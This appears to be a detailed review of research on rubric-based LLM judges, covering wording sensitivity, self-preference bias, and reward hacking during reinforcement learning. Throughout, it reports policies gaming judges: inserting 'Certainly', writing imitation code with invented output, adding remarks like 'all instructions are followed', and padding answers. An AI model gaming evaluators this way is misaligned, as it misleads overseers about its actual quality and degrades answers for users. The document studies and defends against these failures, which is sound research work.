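Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on every judge it clearly affected except Gemini, which was most affected by changes to sentence structure. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model, showed no effect beyond its normal variation. Adding irrelevant details to the rules, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. These figures are not corrected for verdicts that change when the same judge is rerun on the same rules.

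All five judges correctly became more lenient when the rules did. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. High rates are reasonable because people's strict and lenient labels differ on half of the cases in the study's main sample from that benchmark. Weng and colleagues did not establish whether the size of each judge's change was proportionate. They conclude that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength", but the meaningful changes had several times the effect of the meaningless ones.

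The study also classed between 18% and 43% of changed verdicts as "unreasonable", meaning that a harmless rewording had changed the verdict on a clear case. But about 30% would be unreasonable if changes fell at random, because three of the five rewordings counted were harmless and half of the cases in the main sample were clear. The study rates GPT-5.6-sol "fragile" solely because its figure is 31%, which is about what random changes would produce.

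The clear cases alone provide stronger evidence. For the four smaller judges, harmless rewording changed 2.7% to 6.5% more verdicts in these cases than a rerun did. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge consistently called this unsafe, but switched to safe when the exceptions were moved to the front. The new verdict seems correct, so keeping the original wording would have preserved an error.

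Chen and colleagues write in their survey that judges broadly fail all three of these requirements, which overstates the result for thresholds. The definitions and measurements described here are from Weng and colleagues. Elsewhere in the survey, Chen and colleagues also cite Lim and colleagues (2026) for failures of semantic and threshold invariance, but they give no figures from that work, so the citation doesn't strengthen the evidence.

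*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a classifier shown only a criterion's text could predict the judge's verdict better than chance, on both HealthBench and a benchmark of research reports. The paper treats this as a sign that wording influences judges, though it doesn't claim to prove cause. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the text, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. For example, an answer is more likely to mention fluids than to give an exact dose, and a criterion's text shows which one it asks for.

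A developer can repeat Weng and colleagues' test by rewording the rubric a few times, having someone confirm that the meaning is the same, and rescoring a sample of answers. The result applies only to that rubric. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording of the four smaller judges with one set of safety rules, but the most sensitive with a second set. Someone who deliberately searches for wording that moves scores in a chosen direction could produce much larger effects.

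### Self-preference

Who wrote the answer should not matter either, but judges may favour their own answers or those of related models. A high score for its own answers does not show this, because the answers may be good or the judge may be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore look only at criteria that an answer fails:

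overestimation rate = failed criteria that the judge passes ÷ all failed criteria

self-preference ratio = rate for the judge's own answers ÷ average rate for unrelated models' answers

If a judge passes 15% of the criteria its own answers fail and 10% of the criteria other models' answers fail, its ratio is 1.5. A judge that passes 30% of both is more lenient, but its ratio is 1.

Twelve models judged one another's answers on three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the code either passed or failed, so the correct verdicts were known. On HealthBench, where the correct verdicts were uncertain, the reference was the majority vote of five models, one from each model family.

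| Judge | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 overstates the problem. Its verdicts on code were right 97% of the time, so it gave other models very little false credit, and a few errors on its own code produced a large ratio. Its failures may also be harder to spot than those of weaker models. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and 0 in the easiest.

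The Llama and Claude judges showed no self-preference on HealthBench by this measure, but all four judges showed it on LiveCodeBench, so testing a judge for self-preference on one task may not predict how it behaves on another.

Pombal and colleagues also measured the effect on final HealthBench scores. They compared each judge's score for a model with the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all 12 models to remove general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many. Gemma 3 4B also overrated its larger relatives by 5.8 and 8.5 points and underrated GPT-5 by 12.5.

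Some of the 10.9 points may not be self-preference, because several judges from other families also overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points. Gemma 3 4B is also a weak judge, matching the reference on only 71% of criteria, and a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will tend to overrate weak models. But it barely overrated the two Llama models, which scored even lower than it did. Its ratio rose from 1.16 to 1.35 when the researchers compared it only with models of similar quality.

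Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and for those about communication, emergency referrals or global health. It was comparatively weak for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to check. In the haemophilia case, the item "fails to direct the user to emergency help" describes a fault and concerns an emergency referral, so the developer of a medical assistant should avoid having the assistant's own model judge it.

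Using a rubric itself reduces self-preference, which was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote by a panel of five models from different families also cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.15 to 4.18 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. Some bias remained because the judges shared some errors. On IFEval, the third benchmark, which has simple checkable instructions, the panel's reductions were too small to be statistically clear, and asking GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet to reason for longer did not reduce self-preference.

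### When the judge also writes the rubric

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so the self-preference there came from the grading alone. A model that also writes the rubric can influence the score in a second way. ProfBench (2025) is a benchmark whose 38 experts had to write their criteria without help from language models. According to a survey by Chen and colleagues, a controlled comparison in ProfBench found that scores were systematically inflated when the same model wrote the rubric and graded the answers. The survey doesn't give the size of the increase.

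A developer can measure how much a judge's scores change when it uses its own rubric by having two models each write a rubric and grade the same answers with both. If the average score is 70 when the models use their own rubrics and 65 when they use each other's, using their own adds 5 points. Differences in the rubrics' strictness or the judges' leniency cancel out because each rubric and each judge appears once in each average.

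Chen and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues (2025) for contextual criterion drift, in which a judge's standard for a criterion shifts with the context, but they again give no figures. Xu and colleagues measured a related problem, in which changing the order of the criteria moved engagement scores by up to 0.77 points even though the wording of that criterion stayed the same. To test for drift, a developer can have the judge score an answer on one criterion alone, then score it again after showing the judge a much better or much worse answer.

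### Whether a different judge helps

Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that the prompt biases some judges much more than others. Given the same prompts, some judges in Xu and colleagues' study favoured the first option, some the last, and one neither. Reversing the scale reduced agreement on news summaries nine times as much for GPT-4o-mini as for Qwen3.5-27B. Chen and colleagues nevertheless cite both studies when they claim that biases of order, labels and position come from the prompt and are "insensitive to judge model substitution". They attribute self-preference and criterion drift to the judge, and say that these persist when the prompt changes.

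Replacing the judge can therefore remove a format bias, reverse it or make it worse, so a developer has to test the new judge. The other half of the claim is also too strong, because self-preference fell when judges used a rubric instead of comparing answers directly.

Differences between judges also make panels more useful. In Weng and colleagues' tests, when at least one of two judges changed its verdict, both did so in fewer than a fifth of cases. A panel of different models, each given the options in its own random order, might reduce both position bias and self-preference at no more cost than an ordinary panel, though none of these studies tried it.

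In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to combine ten judges' scores. The model explained about 58% of the variation in the target ratings, compared with 50% for a plain average. When they distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them all more generous, the plain average lost up to 40% of its accuracy while the trained model stayed fairly stable. But the target ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, and the distortions kept each judge's ranking of the answers intact. Real changes in wording or order also alter the ranking, which correcting for a judge's general generosity can't undo.

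## Training that exploits the judge's mistakes

If a judge consistently scores one kind of answer too highly, a policy trained on its scores learns to write more answers of that kind. The judge then makes more mistakes, even though the judge itself has not changed.

### How a fixed weakness produces a growing error rate

Suppose a judge wrongly passes every bad answer that ends with a certain reassuring phrase, and otherwise makes no mistakes. At first, 5% of the policy's bad answers end this way, so the judge passes 5% of bad answers. If each round of training doubles the odds that a bad answer ends with the phrase, the judge passes 77% of bad answers after six rounds. If the judge instead passed a random 5% of bad answers, no way of writing would trigger the mistake more often, and the rate would stay at 5%.

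Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using decimal arithmetic, where a program can check every answer exactly. They deliberately introduced faults into the checking program and used its results to train small models. When the program also accepted answers that were close to correct, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising.

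Other faults did more damage. In one run the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another any answer containing "python". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% in the "Certainly" run and fell to 0.6% in the "python" run, compared with 85.6% under a faultless check. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the calculation properly, but to use "python" it learned to write imitation code with an invented output instead of calculating.

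The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results. Rejecting correct answers usually only delayed learning. When the program rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. A rubric score has many parts, so one faulty verdict rarely earns full marks, but the same feedback can operate on each criterion.

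### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this growth in rubric training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, using generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. They repeated each run with a different judge and otherwise identical settings. One judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the other was GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the reference panel more often before training.

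Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions, and both the training judge and the three-model panel graded the answers. The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verdicts on one answer are as follows.

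| Criterion | Weight | Judge, last checkpoint | Judge, now | Panel members passing it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Gives a specific dose | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Mentions fluids | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Recommends clotting factor | 4 | Met | Met | 0 |

The new credit has a total weight of 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, and the whole panel rejects credit with a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 30%. Fluids do not count as false credit because one panel member accepts them, which makes the measure conservative. The clotting factor does not count because its credit is not new.

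| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although their answers were better overall.

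The rate can rise because real improvement has slowed, even if the policy is collecting no more false credit than before. If a policy gains 60 points of deserved credit and 40 of false credit in one period, then 20 and 40 in a later one, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. The panel's own scores help show whether real improvement slowed. For the medical policy trained with the weak judge, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing. Training with the weak judge therefore produced a real improvement, then a longer period in which the reported gains were mostly or entirely false.

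HealthBench shows the same turn with criteria written by physicians and a different judge, GPT-4.1.

| Step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gains. (The paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%.) Stopping at step 200 would have given the weaker, cheaper judge three quarters of the best improvement achieved with the strong one. These gains are measured against a rubric, and even a policy trained with a strong judge can exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

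### Further runs, and the limits of a better judge

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the size of the decline could be partly luck. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline with newer policies and another reference judge. Both teams include researchers from Scale AI. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade test answers every 20 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Constant leniency in either judge could not make the two judges' scores move in opposite directions, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally.

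Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false credit, and it wrongly failed at most 3.1% of the criteria. *MetaRubric* describes an extreme form, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score on a criterion even though the required content is entirely missing. In that study too, training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same remaining criteria for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns no reward on the steps where that criterion is removed. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, the method removes both only 25% of the time, so a second version removes similar criteria together.

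With half of the criteria left out, Claude's average score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. But the science policy trained without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping early would have helped more than dropout did. Every late answer from that policy also hit the length limit, so truncation may explain part of its decline.

The same experiments raise a doubt about POW3R, the method that moves weight towards criteria whose verdicts vary. It had done well on the rubrics used in its own training, but it scored 27.0% on HealthBench's hardest conversations, lower than training with no adjustment. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R puts the most pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. This comparison also comes from a single run.

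Using an accurate judge occasionally might also help. In the arithmetic experiments, when an exact check replaced the faulty one on every tenth step, most of the runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required an exact check on every second step. Nobody has shown that the same intervals would work for rubrics.

Choosing a better judge before training is hard. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model with five different judges and one set of rubrics. The resulting policies scored from 0.296 to 0.339, and the lowest score was below the 0.307 of the developer's own finished version of the model.

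Agreement on a fixed set of answers may not show how well a judge will work in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small models to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's quality ratings, some scoring directly and others reasoning first. Both kinds agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about equally well. But policies trained with the direct judges received rising rewards from them while GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of those policies kept falling, and giving the judges generated rubrics did not fix this. Policies trained with the reasoning judges received very high ratings from GPT-OSS-120B, but largely for answers that misled it too.

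That last result affects how to interpret every experiment that uses a stronger model as the reference. A gap between the two judges is good evidence of exploitation, but close agreement could also mean that the policy has learned to fool both. Mahmoud and colleagues reduce this risk, but don't eliminate it, by using three models from different companies.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote one sentence describing what the training judge had failed to enforce, without mentioning the subject matter. The researchers grouped these descriptions into three kinds of error, each with two forms. The examples below apply them to the haemophilia case.

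| Kind | What the judge accepts | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | One of two required elements | The criterion asks for clotting factor and a dose; the answer gives no dose | 32.9% |
| | Too few items | It asks for three warning signs; the answer lists two | 3.1% |
| Implied content taken as stated | A claim the answer never makes | It asks for a warning that the bleed may be fatal; the answer says "seek care soon" | 17.9% |
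| | A claim without its required support | It asks why fluids are needed; the answer only recommends them | 16.6% |
| Loose matching | A related but different concept | It asks for clotting factor; the answer recommends a blood transfusion | 8.3% |
| | The right topic without the right claim | It asks for a particular dosing interval; the answer discusses dosing in general | 21.1% |

The three kinds accounted for 36.0%, 34.6% and 29.4% of the cases. These shares barely changed during training and were similar in medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

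Mahmoud and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the errors are inherent in checking rubrics, though there are also simpler explanations. Both judges applied the same criteria, and the proportion of compound criteria in a rubric limits how often a judge can accept one that is only half met. OpenAI made both judges, the model that described the errors, and the smaller model that sorted them, so a shared way of reading criteria could also make the proportions look alike.

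Splitting compound criteria would address the largest group of errors. The judges already had instructions to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part, so repeating them would probably achieve little. About two thirds of the false credit involves judges accepting content that is only implied or that loosely matches the criterion, which can happen even when each criterion asks for a single thing. To address those errors, a rubric's author can state the exact claim required, and the judge can quote the passage that makes it.

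### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that uses no judge and costs less than running three expensive models at every checkpoint. It compares what the policy writes on its own with what it would write if it could see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric for each of 300 questions into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the policy can score these answers twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the question:

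gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more likely when the policy can see the rubric. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4, so each token is typically e^−0.4 = 0.67 times as likely without the rubric. If training raises the gap to −0.1, the ratio rises to 0.90, and the policy has come much closer to answering without the rubric as it would with it.

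The rubric-guided answers are a good target. Even before training, the panel gave the medical policy 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric, about twice the best score it reached without the rubric when trained with the weak judge. The rubric-guided answers also stayed good throughout training, so a worse target does not explain why the gap closed.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or reversed, while nothing in the training judge's score indicated that training should stop. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. For the three sizes of medical policy, stopping when the gap peaked would have given a panel score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its highest value, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for the checkpoint that the training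 judge scored highest.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because two measures that both improve early in training and then flatten will correlate closely even if neither is much use for predicting the other. The matching peaks are better evidence, but they come from six runs with related models.

The gap also doesn't show which criteria the judge misreads, or whether the rubric is good. If a rubric rewards long lists, the policy will write long lists when it sees the rubric, and the gap will close as the policy learns to write them without seeing it. The gap may also fail to detect an exploit that the policy uses whether or not it can see the rubric, since the same network produces both probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the gap on a judge with a known bias.

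### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows a judge's biases in advance or when a policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the experimenter knows both. They model a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Since true quality is unobservable, they use an ordinary rubric judge as a stand-in and add one bias on purpose:

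training score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

The ordinary score runs from 0 to 1, so the favoured feature is worth as much as half of the rubric. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. Qwen3-4B was trained with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Qwen3.5-27B both gave the ordinary score and detected the favoured feature.

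The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. It did not do so for blessing phrases on VerInstruct or for the three-part format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced them there, so training had little to reinforce.

Wang and colleagues date the onset to the first training step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature each pass a threshold. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result. An average bonus of 0.10 means that 20% of the answers have the feature, so the rule detects when the trick has spread, whether or not quality has begun to fall.

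The researchers also asked why policies find some biases sooner than others. Over the first 60 steps, they calculated the odds that a good answer contains the feature and divided them by the odds that a bad answer does. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contain it, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) ÷ (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. The table's last column gives the onset estimated by an automatic detector.

| Feature and task | Odds ratio | Onset | Detector's estimate |
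|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases, HealthBench | 1.02 | Step 68 | Step 75 |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 0.91 | Step 91 | Step 86 |
| Particular words, VerInstruct | 1.09 | Step 116 | Step 132 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 0.86 | Step 301 | Step 383 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 0.57 | Step 460 | Step 454 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 0.53 | Step 478 | Step 482 |

Policies tended to find a feature sooner when it already accompanied good answers, as one would expect, since training on quality then spreads the feature too. Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that this pattern holds for other sizes of bonus. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than the favoured words on HealthBench, yet the policy found it about 180 to 190 steps later. How easily the model can produce a feature also matters. When asked directly,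 Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format also spread slowly once the policy had found it.

Exploitation that started later was not necessarily less harmful. Ordinary training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

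The detector is a language model agent that reads the training logs. It sees the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and searches the steps in between for the transition. It found all six cases of exploitation and located the transition with an average error of 20 steps, at a cost of about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that checked 16 fixed steps missed three of the six.

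Much of the specialised agent's advantage comes from one run, the one with favoured words on VerInstruct. A general coding agent using the same language model had an average error of 33 steps, but it did slightly better than the specialised agent when that run is excluded. More importantly, the test included only runs in which exploitation had occurred, so it does not show how often the detector would raise false alarms on healthy training.

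### Planted biases and natural mistakes

CHERRL shows cause clearly because the experimenter adds a single bias and can compare the result with a run without it. That bias is also unusually easy to exploit and to see, since one phrase earns the same large bonus on every question and the answers come to share it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the policies gained false credit one criterion at a time, with no obvious onset. With the weak judge, 39% of the new medical credit and 63% of the new science credit were already false at the first measurement.

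The detection methods therefore don't transfer easily. An agent looking for a repeated phrase could miss thousands of answers that each meet half of a different criterion. The exploitation rate could miss CHERRL's trick, because the bonus is added to the total and doesn't change the verdict on any criterion. But natural exploitation can eventually become visible. Late in Yang and colleagues' training, the policies filled their answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists.

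CHERRL's ordinary judge has natural weaknesses, which the policy may exploit unnoticed while the experimenter watches the planted weakness. Two of the researchers checked this judge at 24 points in training, and their scores differed from its scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports using the judge as a rough reference, but the check is too small to show whether its errors grew during training.

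The two studies agree more on the mechanism than on the size of its effect, and they cover a narrow range of models. Both used a Qwen model, as did 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Gupta and Joshi advise measuring a judge's false passes and false rejections separately, on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. If people find that the judge passes 10% of unmet criteria at the start and 30% at the end, the policy has probably learned to exploit it, even if the judge still scores just as well on the original test set.

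## Training that exploits what the rubric leaves out

A more accurate judge removes much of the false credit in training, but it can reward only what the criteria describe. If the criteria barely cover false claims or padding, a policy can write worse answers and still earn a higher score, even from a judge that makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues look for this effect in the second half of their study, using the medical run with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

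### Two verdicts on the same answers

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 500 medical questions before and after training. The three panel models judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

In 432 pairs, both methods produced a clear majority for one answer, but the majorities agreed in only 27.8% of them. The trained answer won with the rubric and lost without it in 304 pairs, and the reverse happened in 8. The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

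| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The overall rating still fell less after training with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. It dropped by about 1 point in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 after training with GPT-4o-mini.

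### What the weights reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics list what an answer should contain and rarely mention what it should avoid. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions by what the judge has to check.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
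| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Constraints | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness of the whole answer | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

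The model could not classify the remaining 1.1%. Safety disclaimers improved most, and a policy can satisfy many of those criteria by adding the same sentence about seeing a doctor to every answer.

Yang and colleagues, who proposed rubric dropout, reproduce a rubric from the same collection. It is for a question about the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers, which could be answered in one sentence. Two of the 16 criteria reward a brief, focused answer, but others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice.

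During Mahmoud and colleagues' training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As answers to the same question changed from one checkpoint to the next, the share of presence-based criteria they met correlated with their length at 0.525. For absence-based criteria, the correlation was practically zero. The share of presence-based criteria met also correlated with the number of claims (0.439) and the number of false claims (0.204), but not with the proportion of claims that were false (−0.008). The longer answers therefore seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

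### A short answer and a long one

Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the rubric gives 90% of its weight to content. One answer has four sentences, all true. Another has thirty, and falsely says that antibiotics will reduce the swelling and that a bruised sprain always needs surgery.

| Criterion | Points available | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest the ankle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
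| Use a wrapped ice pack | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| See a doctor if the ankle can't bear weight | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Use a compression bandage | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Raise the ankle | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Start gentle movement after a few days | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes no false claims | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **11 (0.55)** | **15 (0.75)** |

Every verdict is correct, and the long answer wins. Its advice about the bandage and raising the ankle is useful and deserves some credit for completeness, but few readers would accept the antibiotics and the surgery to get it. To reverse the result, the last criterion would have to be worth more than 6 points, which is over a quarter of the total weight.

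The penalty also applies only once. Suppose each further sentence has a 10% chance of earning 3 points and a 10% chance of being false. Until the answer contains a false claim, each added sentence gains 0.3 points and loses 0.2 on average. After that, it still gains 0.3 but loses nothing, so the incentive to keep writing is even stronger.

### How strong the evidence is

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is correlational. Comparing answers to the same question controls for differences in question difficulty, but not for the trend over training. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once.

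*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly fills both gaps. Adding correct but unrequested material to an untrained model's answers raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and 10.8 in science, so the reward favours longer answers even before training. The study also used three training runs, and the policy's score on the physicians' consensus criteria fell in all of them. In a retrained set of medical models, the average score on those criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

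The rubric-free judges are a bigger problem. Mahmoud and colleagues gave them no list of criteria for each question, but did define the five qualities in the table and tell them to count false claims. The judges also had to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that was fully accurate, and to count padding against both conciseness and relevance. These standards are sensible, but they come close to describing the difference between the two models. The result shows that the rubrics and the instructions reward different things, though it is weaker evidence of which answers a patient or doctor would choose.

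Other judges may not agree either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models that weren't shown a rubric compared answers from before and after training that used an ordinary weighted sum. The table shows how often each preferred the answers from before training, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
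| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse after training and the writing better. In science, they gave almost opposite verdicts on the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' best science policy won 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model, a margin that a different judge could easily reverse. Neither study asked people which answers they preferred, so the evidence for a decline in quality is much stronger in medicine, where both judges found one, than elsewhere.

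Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their analysis on HealthBench questions and found a smaller decline. Factual correctness fell by 0.42 points and the overall rating by 0.24, and the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the pairs with a clear result under both methods. They link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The rubrics' balance cannot explain the smaller drop in rubric-free ratings, because the judges did not see those rubrics and the policy had not trained on them. A more likely reason is that answers to these questions became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times in the main test.

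### Missing penalties or a faulty sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. The policy trained on the sum scored 26.0 on the physicians' consensus criteria. Keeping the wording of the criteria but grouping them, so that an answer had to meet every criterion in a group, raised the score to 34.9. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only from 26.0 to 27.1. Tripling the weights of critical criteria and penalising needless tests gave a score of 25.3.

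Removing ProRubric's failure clauses, which are penalties that can each void a group's credit, lowered the policy's score from 36.8 to 34.5. That drop is within the variation between training runs, so adding penalties achieved little once the criteria were grouped. But the test is imperfect, because the researchers removed only sentences with obvious wording about failure.

Neither explanation accounts for the whole loss. The ProRubric policy still scored well below the untrained model, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The two causes can also combine, since a sum rewards each addition separately and the rubric may have few penalties to discourage additions.

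The rubrics still have some use. A model trained to imitate answers from the same collection, each the highest-scoring of six attempts, reached 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, well above the untrained model. Those answers may have come from a stronger model, but choosing the best of six also gives far less opportunity to exploit a rubric's gaps than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

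### Penalising known tricks

The simplest remedy is to add a criterion for each trick that developers have seen. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early runs the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers therefore added two criteria to every rubric. One rules out oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

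These two criteria had an unusually strong effect because the policy received a reward only if its answer met every criterion, so an answer containing self-praise received none. If the reward had been a sum of ten equally weighted criteria, self-praise would have reduced it by a tenth, and the policy could have made up the loss on other criteria.

He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments and that the tricks returned when they removed the criteria. They give examples but no measured rate. Their published gains are for the whole method, which also included a judge trained on human verdicts. On the AdvancedIF benchmark, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow the instructions, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room for improvement.

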